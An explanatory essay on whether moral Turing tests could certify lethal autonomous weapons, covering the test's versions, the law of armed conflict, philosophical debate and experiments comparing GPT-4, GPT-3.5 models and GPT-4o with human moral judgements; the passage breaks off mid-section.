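# Moral Turing Tests as Certification for Lethal Autonomous Weapons

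## What is a moral Turing test, and what would a weapon have to prove?

A moral Turing test (MTT) is a way of judging a machine's moral competence, meaning its ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation and act accordingly. Judges compare the machine's moral answers or actions with a human's, without knowing which are which. The machine passes if the judges do no better than chance at telling them apart. The idea adapts the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal about machine intelligence. Philosophers have discussed it mostly for robots in general, but if it were applied to weapons, the judges would be assessing decisions to kill.

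*Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman, 2012) opens with an armed sentry robot that detects shapes and motion, sorts threats from harmless objects and shoots at the threats. (South Korea had already deployed a sentry robot, but it only alerted a human operator, who decided whether to fire.) Suppose an army tests a similar robot for guarding the perimeter of a military base. It mixes several hundred of the robot's decisions to shoot or hold fire with those of trained soldiers who faced the same situations, and gives the whole set to a panel of experienced officers. The officers cannot tell which decisions are the robot's, so the army concludes that the robot has a soldier's judgement and may stand guard alone.

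Something close to a moral Turing test has had a public advocate since at least 2008, when the barrister and engineer Chris Elliot suggested a "military Turing test" as the route to legal deployment. Engadget's *Military Turing test to make autonomous war robots legal* (2008) reported his argument that the law already forbids weapons that are inherently unable to tell civilian from military targets, so a machine that showed it could tell them apart would escape the prohibition. According to Singularity Weblog's *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, Elliot held that no state could lawfully deploy a fully autonomous system until one had passed the test. Engadget added that it was still unclear how anyone would run it.

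Kenneth Anderson described a stricter standard in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), an Opinio Juris post announcing his essay with Matthew Waxman. To pass the post's "ethical Turing Test", a robot soldier would have to behave in a way nobody could distinguish from the behaviour of a morally ideal human. But Anderson did not recommend the test as a licensing procedure. He thought regulators should follow the technology step by step and leave the perfect robot soldier to thought experiments.

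### Turing's imitation game

Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes Turing's original game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man, while the man tries to mislead. In a second version, a computer takes the man's place and the interrogator has to find the computer. The computer does well enough if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man did. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with the question of whether a computer could do well in this game. Likewise, the judges in a moral Turing test compare what the machine does with what people do, and don't have to settle whether it understands right and wrong.

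Philosophers disagree about what passing the Turing test shows. Turing was not defining intelligence, and he said in a 1952 radio broadcast that he did not want to define thinking. The philosopher James Moor therefore read the test as a source of evidence. If a machine passed a rigorous version, we would have good grounds to infer that it was intelligent, though poor performances later could overturn the inference. Proudfoot rejects this reading, citing a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training. If he was right, whether a machine is intelligent is not a fact independent of the observer, so a pass cannot be evidence of such a fact.

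For a weapon, only Moor's reading, which treats a pass as evidence, is useful. If the sentry shoots a man who is surrendering, he is dead whatever the panel thought of the sentry's earlier decisions. A certificate therefore has to be evidence about what the machine will do, and further evidence can change the verdict.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. This follows the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, which Sparrow quotes in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*. Under the department's 2023 directive, quoted by Heller (2023), the category explicitly includes weapons that a human supervisor can override.

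*Morally Repugnant Weaponry* (Leveringhaus 2022) explains the usual terms for these arrangements. The operator of an in-the-loop weapon makes each decision to apply force, the operator of an on-the-loop weapon stands by and can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon has no operator once it is deployed. Leveringhaus calls only out-of-the-loop weapons "autonomous". The broader American usage, which includes on-the-loop weapons, suits this question better because a supervisor who doesn't intervene has left the choice of target to the machine.

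Humans still program the mission and set the category of target. A weapon programmed to hunt enemy tanks will attack only what it classifies as an enemy tank, but Leveringhaus notes that its programmers would find it hard to predict which tank it will attack, where or when. Having a human in the loop does not always add much. In a comment on the Opinio Juris post, Ian Henderson mentioned cases of friendly fire by Patriot air-defence batteries in which the operator had authorised the launch because he trusted the system's identification of the target.

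Some such weapons are decades old. Once a person puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun in automatic mode, it shoots at incoming missiles without waiting for further approval. Few people would want a moral test for Phalanx in that role. People want one when the target, or someone near it, is a human being.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

"Moral machine" can mean several things, so a certificate has to specify which meaning applies. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sets out the most widely used scheme.

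An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose operation has good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's mildest example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An anti-personnel mine is also an ethical-impact agent, since it has an enormous moral impact even though it cannot take account of who steps on it.

An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features, much like the balance check a cash machine makes before it pays out. Anderson and Waxman describe a weapon of this type in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They write that early autonomous weapons from responsible states will probably have hard rules, for example that the weapon may not fire, or must check with an operator first, if it identifies any human within a set radius of the target.

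An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the morally relevant facts in many different situations and reach a reasonable decision when principles conflict. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) imagine a robot ordered to attack a house that shelters insurgents. Its sensors detect many children through the walls, and it refuses the order. Whether this robot is an explicit agent depends on how it reached that decision. If it compared the number of children with a fixed limit, it is still an implicit agent with a good safety feature. An explicit agent would have to consider who the insurgents were, what they were about to do, and whether the attack could wait until the children had left.

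A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. A soldier is one example. No machine qualifies, and Moor doubts that one will in the foreseeable future. Moral agency begins at this level. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and can bear responsibility for what it does.

A certificate for a weapon like the sentry would have to establish explicit agency. Moor recommends that target for robot ethics generally, because he thinks full agency is too ambitious for now and implicit agency is not enough. He cites armed drones and "battle bots" operating near civilians as one reason for urgency. An implicit agent hardly needs a moral Turing test. If the rule is "do not fire with a person inside fifty metres", engineers can put mannequins inside fifty metres and see whether the weapon fires. Comparing decisions could not reveal full agency, because a log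 of shots fired and withheld does not show consciousness or free will. *Issues in robot ethics* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) describes a system that passes the test as only an early step towards an artificial moral agent.

Explicit agency is still hard to certify. Czyszczoń (2025) writes in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* that most current AI applications, including autonomous vehicles, are better seen as implicit agents, and that explicit agency remains largely a research programme. Language models fit this description less well, since they will argue through a moral dilemma at length when asked. Moor's definition also makes certification difficult, because it requires explicit agents to act *from* ethics and not merely according to it, and two machines could make the same decisions while only one of them acted from ethics.

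### The rules a lethal decision must meet

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets the minimum standard of moral competence for an autonomous weapon. Obeying it is arguably necessary, as Schieman puts it, for using such weapons to be morally acceptable, though perhaps not sufficient. Its general rules apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others, but states have not yet agreed on rules specific to them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had left it unclear whether any future measures would be binding.

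*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Part of this is recognition, which machines can be very good at. Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, accepts that machines may now surpass people at observing and recognising, but argues that distinction also takes judgement based on awareness of the situation, and that the technology of the time did not meet the legal standard for this. A camera can show that a man near a fence is carrying a rifle. Judging whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals requires knowing where he is, what has happened that week and how he reacts to a warning.

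*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. The civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A program would have to estimate the harm and the advantage, compare them against some threshold, and hold fire if the harm is excessive, but nobody has such a threshold. Anderson and Waxman call the comparison "apples and oranges" and report that no accepted formula settles particular cases, so some military lawyers reason from earlier situations, looking for similarities and differences. Lin and colleagues ask whether a force may kill one high-ranking combatant if the attack also kills five civilians, and observe that a robot may need an exact number where the rules give none.

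Much of the appeal of a moral Turing test is that it doesn't need an answer key. Since testers have none to mark the machine against, the obvious alternative is to compare its conduct with that of competent humans.

*Precautions in attack* are duties that begin before anyone fires. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies many of these rules, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A test that presents finished scenarios and records only "fire" or "hold fire" would miss most of this, because a careful soldier often waits or moves to get a better view instead.

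The last rule protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 of the same protocol forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A lawful target can become protected in a second, by dropping a weapon or falling over. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons, sets out the critics' objection that machines cannot read the subtle cues involved. Lin and colleagues reply that human soldiers also find these distinctions difficult and often get them wrong.

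These rules are harder to satisfy in some places than in others. Anderson and Waxman suggest that the same system might be unlawful in urban infantry fighting but lawful where there are few or no civilians, as in undersea combat between machines. Government lawyers who review new weapons, as Article 36 of the protocol requires, therefore have to ask where and how a weapon will operate. Any certificate would also have to specify the use it covers.

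### From a pass to permission

The case for letting the sentry stand guard alone can now be put as an argument in three steps:

1. The machine passes a moral Turing test.
2. Therefore it is morally competent.
3. Therefore armed forces may use it to kill without a further human decision.

The first step is a factual question, but the answer depends heavily on who judges, which cases they see, and which humans' conduct sets the pass mark. Elliot's proposal and Anderson's ideal soldier set different standards, and Lin and colleagues choose a third, which is that the machine commit fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers do. They think this may sadly be a low hurdle.

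Moving to the second step means inferring an ability from a sample of behaviour. Moor accepts such inferences within limits. He thinks we can gather evidence about a robot's competence as we do about a person's, by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it for justifications. He considers justifications more credible evidence, because humans often disagree about the decisions. This evidence establishes competence only "for that area" of decision-making. A robot's good decisions at a fence would be weak evidence of how it would behave on patrol in a village.

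The third step needs a moral premise that test data cannot supply. In Moor's example, a robot might be perfectly competent to choose your next meal, and you could still reasonably prefer to choose it yourself. The objection is more serious when the decision is whether to kill. Some critics hold that taking the human moral agent out of the firing decision is wrong in itself, however well the machine performs. Anderson and Waxman find this hard to argue with because it rests on a principle that one either accepts or does not, but they expect attitudes to shift as people come to trust machines such as driverless cars with their lives. That expectation draws on the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, which is that they would comply with the law more strictly than soldiers and so reduce suffering. Someone who finds that case convincing may think it wrong to withhold a competent machine.

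People can therefore reject the argument for different reasons. A sceptic about the technology denies that any machine will pass the test. A sceptic about testing might accept that a machine will pass but doubt that this shows competence. An opponent of delegated killing can accept that the machine is competent and still refuse to permit its use, so better test results will not change that opponent's mind.

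Distinguishing between a test, certification and a licence helps to separate these disputes. A *test* is a procedure that yields a result, such as the panel's failure to pick out the robot. *Certification* is a formal finding that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use, such as a sentry with particular sensors guarding a particular sort of perimeter. A *licence* is permission to use the system. It may require more than certification, such as a named commander who will answer for what the machine does.

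In practice, certification and licence are easily confused. Replying to a reader on Opinio Juris, Anderson described a British Ministry of Defence report that made the last commander in the chain responsible for an autonomous weapon, but gave that commander a safe harbour if the weapon had a certificate of legality. Anderson thought this "smacks of wanting it both ways". Under such a rule, a commander could cite the certificate as a defence against blame, although the people who issued it had examined only the machine.

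## How do the different versions of the test work?

The moral Turing test comes from *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), in which the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described three versions. In the conversation version, judges question a human and a machine about morality and guess which is the machine. In the action version, judges make the same guess after reading descriptions of what a human and a machine did. In the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), judges instead say which of the two is less moral.

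A machine can pass one version of the test and fail another with the same decision. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who designs ethical controls for military robots, has described a drone that finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The convoy is a lawful target, but the patients, the residents and the taxi driver are not. Suppose the drone follows the convoy for forty minutes and destroys it on an empty road. Suppose also that a human pilot in the same situation fires a small missile straight away, because the trucks may scatter. The missile stops the convoy and kills the taxi driver.

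### Talking about morality

The conversation version keeps Turing's arrangement but limits the discussion to moral questions. The judge exchanges written messages with two hidden parties, one human and one machine, and then says which is the machine. Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, quotes the original pass condition, under which a machine counts as a moral agent if the judges "cannot identify the machine at above chance accuracy".

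Calling a machine a moral agent because it converses well is a strong claim. Six years later, Allen took a more modest position with Wallach and Smit in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006). They postponed the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and described the engineering problem as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. With that aim, the test measures moral competence rather than moral agency.

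"Above chance" is a statistical condition, because a judge who guesses will be right about half the time but will sometimes do better by luck. Over 100 conversations, guessing gives 59 or more correct answers about 4 per cent of the time. A tester who accepts the customary 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would therefore fail a machine that judges identified 59 times but pass one they identified 58 times. Allen, Varner and Zinser's wording of the condition doesn't specify the number of judges or conversations, so the tester has to choose both.

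The design avoids the question of what morality is, because philosophers, as Stahl notes, find it hard to agree on an answer. In the convoy case, the judge can rely on a feel for how people talk about such things and doesn't need a theory of how many civilian deaths a convoy is worth.

That is also the weakness. Suppose the judge asks both parties about the convoy. The pilot says he saw the trucks start their engines, thought the taxi was empty, and has hardly slept since. The drone's software, if it works by fixed constraints, may be able to report only that there were protected buildings inside the blast radius and that it held fire until there were none. A judge would identify it as the machine within a minute, and the drone would fail even though it had harmed no civilians. If engineers attached a language model that could explain the decision fluently and with some feeling, the same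 drone might pass, but so might a drone that had bombed the hospital.

A Kantian could accept some of this emphasis on talk. Kant thought that a good act has to come from a sense of duty, which the agent reaches by reasoning, and an agent that reasons ought to be able to give its reasons. John Stuart Mill held that the motive doesn't affect whether an act is right, so by his standard the drone did well and its poor conversation is irrelevant. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm similarly write that treating good behaviour as a sign of goodness fits a utilitarian view, but that for most moral philosophers the agent's reasoning counts too. But even a Kantian has reason to worry about the conversation version, because people can give excellent reasons that they never act on. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, point out that someone can correctly say that helping a person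 in need is good and never help anybody.

### Judging actions without names

Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a version based on actions instead of conversation. The judge reads what Allen, Wallach and Smit, repeating the original wording, call "pairs of descriptions of actual, morally-significant actions of a human and an AMA" (artificial moral agent). The testers first remove every reference that would identify the agents. The judge then says which description in each pair belongs to the machine, and the machine fails if the judge is right more often than chance. The question and the pass mark are the same as in the conversation version.

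For the convoy, one description might read, "The agent followed the vehicles for forty minutes and destroyed them on an open road." The other might read, "The agent immediately fired a small missile at the lead vehicle. The convoy stopped. A taxi driver died." Neither agent has to explain anything, so the drone's clumsy way of talking no longer counts against it.

The clues are hard to remove. A tester might want to delete the figure of forty minutes of unbroken tracking because it suggests a machine. But the drone's conduct was also better than the pilot's because it waited. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take precautions, and waiting for a safer moment can be one of them. A description that left out the wait would hide a large part of what the judge is supposed to assess.

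Thomas and Hussain object that the action version still doesn't test action. They argue that descriptions of actions cannot guarantee that an agent really performs those actions in a morally relevant situation, and that the machine is still only attaching moral labels to cases that other people put to it. The first point is fair, since a judge who sees only a written description depends on whoever wrote it. The second misreads the design, because the machine doesn't label anything in the action version. It has already acted, and the judge reads the descriptions. Taken literally, the word "actual" in the original would also mean that a drone needed a record of real attacks before anyone could test it for permission to make them. In practice, testers would have to use exercises and simulations.

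The action version also has a fault, which led to the comparative test. Judges might recognise a machine because it consistently behaves better than people do. Suppose that over 100 pairs like the one above, the drone is regularly more patient than the human, and the judges, who expect patience from machines, identify it 80 times. The drone fails because it spared the taxi drivers, and an engineer who wanted it to pass would have to make it sometimes kill one.

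Judges' beliefs about machines determine whether better conduct gives the machine away. Judges who think of military robots as ruthless would attribute the patient tracking to the human. They might misidentify the drone 80 times out of 100, and it would pass easily, because the condition only rules out identifying it more often than chance. The same 100 decisions would then fail with one panel and pass with another, even if both panels agreed about which conduct was better.

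### Which agent is less moral?

In the comparative test, the judge can read the same paired descriptions, still without names, but must say whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges do not pick it as the less moral agent significantly more often than they pick the human. Judges do not have to guess which agent is which, so a machine no longer fails for being recognisable.

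The drone's decision to wait now counts in its favour. Most judges would presumably call the pilot the less moral of the two. If the other pairs went the same way, the drone would pass easily, even though it failed on the same record when judges who expect patience from machines had to identify it. The results can also split the other way. Judges who expect machines to be careful would tend to mistake a reckless drone that fires at once, even when the taxi is full, for the human, so it would pass the action version. But they would repeatedly pick the drone if asked which agent was less moral, and it would fail.

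Some later writers use a different pass condition from the original. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) say that an AI passes if judges find its moral quality equal to or greater than the human's. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe the aim as finding out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. If judges call a drone the less moral agent in 55 pairs out of 100, it passes under the original condition, since a gap of that size could easily be luck. It narrowly fails if equal quality means being picked as less moral no more often than the human, and it is nowhere near unfailingly more moral. A reader of a certificate that said only "passed the cMTT" could not tell whether the weapon was better than a human or slightly worse.

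Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves had doubts about the comparative test, partly because it scores the machine's conduct as a whole. A machine could do something terrible, worse than anything the human did, and still pass if judges rated it favorably in enough of the other pairs. For example, a drone might handle 199 convoys with great care and then bomb a hospital when dealing with the next one. Allen and his colleagues suggested a stricter rule, under which the machine fails if judges rate it worse than the human in any pair.

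Under this rule, a machine that bombed a hospital would fail, but the rule is very hard to satisfy when judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly prefers the human in one pair out of a hundred, a faultless machine has about a 13 per cent chance of passing a test of 200 pairs. Testers would need several judges for each pair, and a rule for how many must agree before a verdict counts.

Their other doubt was that matching human beings, who often behave badly, may be too low a standard.

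The comparative test also depends on where each description ends. In the convoy example, the drone's decision to wait turned out well. If the trucks had reached the front during those forty minutes and delivered shells that killed a dozen soldiers, a judge who knew this might think the pilot had chosen better, but a judge who read only about the decision to wait would not. Testers have to decide how much of the aftermath to include, and that choice could change the result even if the facts about what each agent did stay the same.

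Wallach and Allen returned to the subject in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They knew about these problems but still thought that a test of this kind might be the only workable standard. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm give a reason to agree. They write that intentions and motives may well matter, but that performance is all we have to go on when we judge the moral actions of people or robots. This is truer of people than of robots, because engineers can at least inspect a drone's software, even if they cannot always make sense of it, while nobody can inspect a pilot's judgement that way.

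In *The Turing triage test*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow sets out a test of moral standing rather than moral competence. A machine passes when we might reasonably save it instead of a human being.

### A military test and a restricted one

In 2014 Anne Gerdes, a Danish philosopher of technology, proposed a Moral Military Turing Test for lethal robots. She used it mainly as a starting point for discussing how to program a machine's morality. She thought the most promising approach was a hybrid in which designers build in a moral framework and the machine also learns from experience. But she doubted that a computer could ever have what Aristotle called *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to recognize what a particular situation requires. She was also unwilling to let humans and machines share responsibility in war, because respecting victims' dignity requires that somebody can answer for their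 deaths.

A year later Gerdes and the logician Peter Øhrstrøm worked out what a machine would need inside it to pass a moral Turing test in a narrow field. They began with Arthur Prior, the twentieth-century philosopher who founded the modern logic of time. Prior believed that our present obligation could be "automatically inferred" from a complete description of the situation and a complete set of the relevant moral rules. Nobody will ever have either, and part of the difficulty is what engineers call the frame problem. A formal description has to leave out most of the world, and no formula can determine in advance which omissions are safe. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm therefore settled for a robot that works in a restricted domain, within a limited region of space and time.

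Inside that domain, the robot reasons about a branching future. In their own example, an agent at a starting point, S0, must choose between two scenarios, S1 and S2. Each branches again, which gives four possible courses of events, or "chronicles". For the drone, S0 is the moment it finds the convoy. If it attacks at once (S1), the taxi driver may be in his car or may have gone for coffee. If it waits (S2), the convoy may drive out to the empty road or disperse among the apartment buildings. The robot needs a procedure for evaluating the four chronicles.

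The logic uses a few operators. F(1) means "it will be the case one unit of time from now", M means "it is possible that", and N means "it is necessary that". Take the unit as an hour, and let *p* stand for "the taxi driver is unharmed". When the drone finds the convoy, two statements are true:

- MF(1)*p*: it is possible that the driver will be unharmed in an hour.
- MF(1)not-*p*: it is possible that he will not be.

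Neither outcome is necessary, so NF(1)*p* and NF(1)not-*p* are both false. Yet one of the two will happen, so "F(1)*p* or F(1)not-*p*" is true. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm choose the Ockhamist model of time, in which this last statement always holds, because they find it closer to everyday reasoning than the model Prior preferred. The open future matters because moral reasoning assumes that the agent could do either thing. They say a robot doesn't have to be free to pass the test, but it needs a representation of what acting freely means, which the branches provide.

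They then add an operator O, for "it is obligatory that", and consider how it should relate to the others. One candidate is the principle, which they call Kantian, that whatever is obligatory must be possible:

OF(1)*p* → MF(1)*p*

Under one candidate principle, the drone can be obliged to ensure that the driver is unharmed in an hour only if he is unharmed in at least one available future. So if he dies in every available future, the drone has no obligation to save him. Under another, named after the logician Jaakko Hintikka, whatever is impossible is forbidden. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm leave open which of these principles a working system should adopt.

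None of this specifies the drone's obligations. Prior refused to define obligation as whatever has the best total consequences. He thought the idea of total consequences made no sense, because later events depend on many other people's free choices. The convoy's commander and the taxi driver, for example, will both make decisions that the drone cannot settle in advance. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm would fill in O with formal rules and principles suited to the context, and some reasoning about probabilities. A rule against attacking hospitals fits this scheme well, but proportionality fits badly because it has no agreed threshold. The logic can apply a threshold consistently only after someone has chosen one by other means.

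Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think early prototypes are not far off, but they concede that people will always be able to find cases outside a system's intended domain where it fails. Such cases are easy to invent for the convoy. The trucks might be carrying prisoners, or the hospital might have an anti-aircraft gun on its roof. A designer can add a rule for each case, but there will always be others that the rules don't cover.

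Their main illustration comes from the film *I, Robot* (2004). A detective named Spooner is trying to save a twelve-year-old girl from drowning in a river when a robot rescues him instead, because it calculates that he has the better chance of survival. The robot's choice is defensible both on utilitarian grounds and under the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect of doing good. Spooner is certain that a human would have gone for the girl. If judges share his view of what humans do, the robot will fail the action version at once. In the comparative test, the result would depend on how many judges think a child's small chance of survival should take priority over an adult's larger one.

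Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that human ethics will always go beyond any formal system. They base this on the case above and on the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup's account of ethics as a response to the trust people place in one another. A scene from a film is weak support for such a general claim. A programmer could make the robot do what Spooner wanted by adding a rule that gives priority to children. But the programmer would know to add the rule only after someone had objected to the first rescue, and if the machine were a weapon, people would already have died by then.

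Gerdes and Øhrstrøm do not think incompleteness rules a machine out of the test, because humans also have to revise their moral views when they meet new cases. But they warn that a system able to pass might still not make satisfactory decisions in practice. They propose adding components based on trust, so that the machine can learn from experience and from the right people. In a weapon, this learning would undermine the certificate, because the judges would have assessed the drone only as it was on the day of the test. After learning from a year of patrols, it might treat the next convoy quite differently.

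## What happened when researchers ran such tests on AI?

For two decades the moral Turing test was mostly a subject of philosophical debate. One early attempt to turn it into a procedure, *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021), surveyed 422 South Korean schoolchildren aged about ten to set a pass mark for future healthcare robots. It did not test any machines. The online questionnaire asked the children to imagine being a robot called Aimer and decide whether Aimer should bring sweets to a boy with bad teeth after his parents had disapproved, and whether it should secretly fetch him some from a neighbour. A robot would pass if it responded much as the children did.

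Researchers began running these tests on actual machines once language models could write plausible moral opinions. In each test, it matters who judged, whether the judges had any reason to judge carefully, and who served as the comparator, meaning the human or group whose conduct sets the pass mark.

### GPT-4 against philosophy students

Aharoni and colleagues believed their 2024 experiment was the first systematic run of either the original test or the comparative one. They asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five acts did serious harm, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint. The other five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act to compare with the AI's.

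GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, answered the same ten questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each. They told it to stay under 600 characters and deleted phrases like "In my opinion", which opened almost all of its answers. Its answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. On the robbery, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 wrote of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy".

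The researchers recruited American adults online as judges, matching the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The paper's abstract lists 299 judges, but the analysis covers the 286 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Each earned three dollars for finishing, regardless of how well they judged.

In the first stage, the researchers showed the judges each pair side by side without mentioning a computer. The judges answered ten questions about each pair, including which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and could say they had no preference. When the researchers asked afterwards who they thought had written the passages, only seven people suspected a non-human source, so this stage really was blind.

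GPT-4 won on seven of the ten questions. For each question, the researchers measured its lead as the number of pairs, out of ten, in which a judge chose GPT-4 minus the number in which the judge chose the student. The average lead was almost three pairs for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality, and just over one for virtue, fairness and being a better person. There was no reliable difference for compassion, emotion and bias. These results are enough to pass the comparative test, even on the stricter readings of its pass mark, but the lead was largest for intelligence and rationality, which a wicked person could also have.

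The researchers then told the judges that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and asked them which one. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but the judges chose correctly about 71 per cent of the time, averaged over the ten pairs. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for an act of arson to 82 per cent for trying on a shirt in a shop. Four judges in five were right more than half the time. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) misreported this figure as success in about 80 per cent of cases. Age, education, politics and experience with chatbots made no detectable difference.

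So the same ten answers passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried that a machine might give itself away by being better than people. Eyal Aharoni, the study's lead author, thought this had happened, and told Dolan that people could recognise the AI "because it was too good". The paper offers this only as one possible explanation.

The quality of GPT-4's answers may not be the best explanation for how the judges spotted them. When the researchers asked what had seemed different about the computer's answers, 70 per cent of the judges picked word choice, 70 per cent length, 58 per cent how emotional the explanation was, and 48 per cent how rational it was. The judges gave these reasons after learning that a chatbot was involved, so they may be rationalising. But another result also counts against quality as the explanation. The judges preferred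 GPT-4 more strongly on the harmful acts than on the breaches of convention, yet they were slightly better at spotting it on the breaches of convention. If they had recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, they should have been better at spotting it on the harmful acts.

Style may also explain why people preferred GPT-4. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, makes this argument. Aharoni and colleagues had already conceded that style and content are hard to separate, because readers partly infer the quality of a message from its wording. Although the judges preferred GPT-4, when asked how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, they gave an average answer a little below "somewhat".

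In this experiment, GPT-4 also only commented on what people had done, so Thomas and Hussain's complaint about machines that only label other people's cases applies here.

### A bonus for spotting the machine

The second experiment used older models and harder questions. It appeared first as a preprint by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), *The Moral Turing Test*, and then in a journal as *A moral Turing test* (2026). Thirty people and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, responded to 60 scenarios, each time with a yes or no and a written reason.

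Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the "personal" dilemmas, the respondent has to do the harm at close quarters, for example by pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. A further 230 people then read the responses, guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reasoning. They earned five cents for each correct guess, for an average bonus of £1.46, but nothing extra for careful moral judgement.

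Humans and models both gave less support to sacrificing someone when the harm was personal, but the difference was much larger for the models. The gap between impersonal and personal dilemmas was about 0.7 times the usual spread of answers for the human respondents, 2.2 times for davinci-002 and 12 times for davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the newer model towards socially acceptable answers and made its output less varied. Neither model was more utilitarian than the human respondents, and davinci-003 was less utilitarian than they were on personal dilemmas.

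The judges identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time with davinci-002 and 71 per cent with davinci-003, so the more advanced model was easier to identify. Its answers tended to restate the question. In a scenario about whether a driver might leave a man in need at the roadside to save the car's leather seats, davinci-003's answer began with the statement that it was not "appropriate" to leave him there. Judges also used length, typing errors and the use of "I" as clues.

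The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten davinci-002's answers and add typing errors. Detection fell, dropping below 60 per cent on the personal dilemmas, but stayed above chance. The rewriting brought the model closer to passing the original test without improving its moral judgement.

People agreed more with the human answers in scenarios where nothing moral was at stake. On personal dilemmas they agreed more with the machine's answers, although this preference was statistically reliable only for davinci-003. On impersonal dilemmas they showed no clear preference. Firing a missile from a distance is more like diverting the trolley, an impersonal dilemma, than pushing a man off a bridge, a personal one, so the preference for machine answers did not appear in the dilemmas that most resemble a weapon's decisions.

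The judges also agreed less with answers they *believed* a machine had written, regardless of who had written them, though for davinci-003's personal dilemmas this difference was too small to be reliable. In the hardest cases, people tended to like the machine's answers but think humans had written them. Aharoni's judges had rated the passages without suspecting a computer, but officers on a panel assessing a robot sentry would know that some of the decisions were the robot's. They would try to guess which ones, and their guesses could affect their moral verdicts even if nobody told them the answer.

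Judges also tended to disagree with justifications that used words like "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with those that used "murder". Some of this probably reflects the scenarios, since the first group of words appears most in the personal dilemmas, where few people endorsed the sacrifice. It is still a problem for a military test, because an honest account of a proportionality judgement would often use the words associated with disagreement.

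### Against a professional ethicist

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a more demanding standard than undergraduates or online volunteers. They chose Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above Appiah's for morality, trustworthiness and correctness, and also above that of a representative sample of Americans. As with GPT-4, people rated the model's answers well but could still tell which ones it had written.

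Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, found two weaknesses in this test. Some of the columns were old enough to have been in GPT-4o's training data, and the judges were lay people, who might miss a subtle flaw in an ethical argument.

Their own study used twenty columns published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so it could match his style. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. The experts received a $250 gift card. The dilemmas belonged to the newspaper's readers, so none of the judges had to live with the advice.

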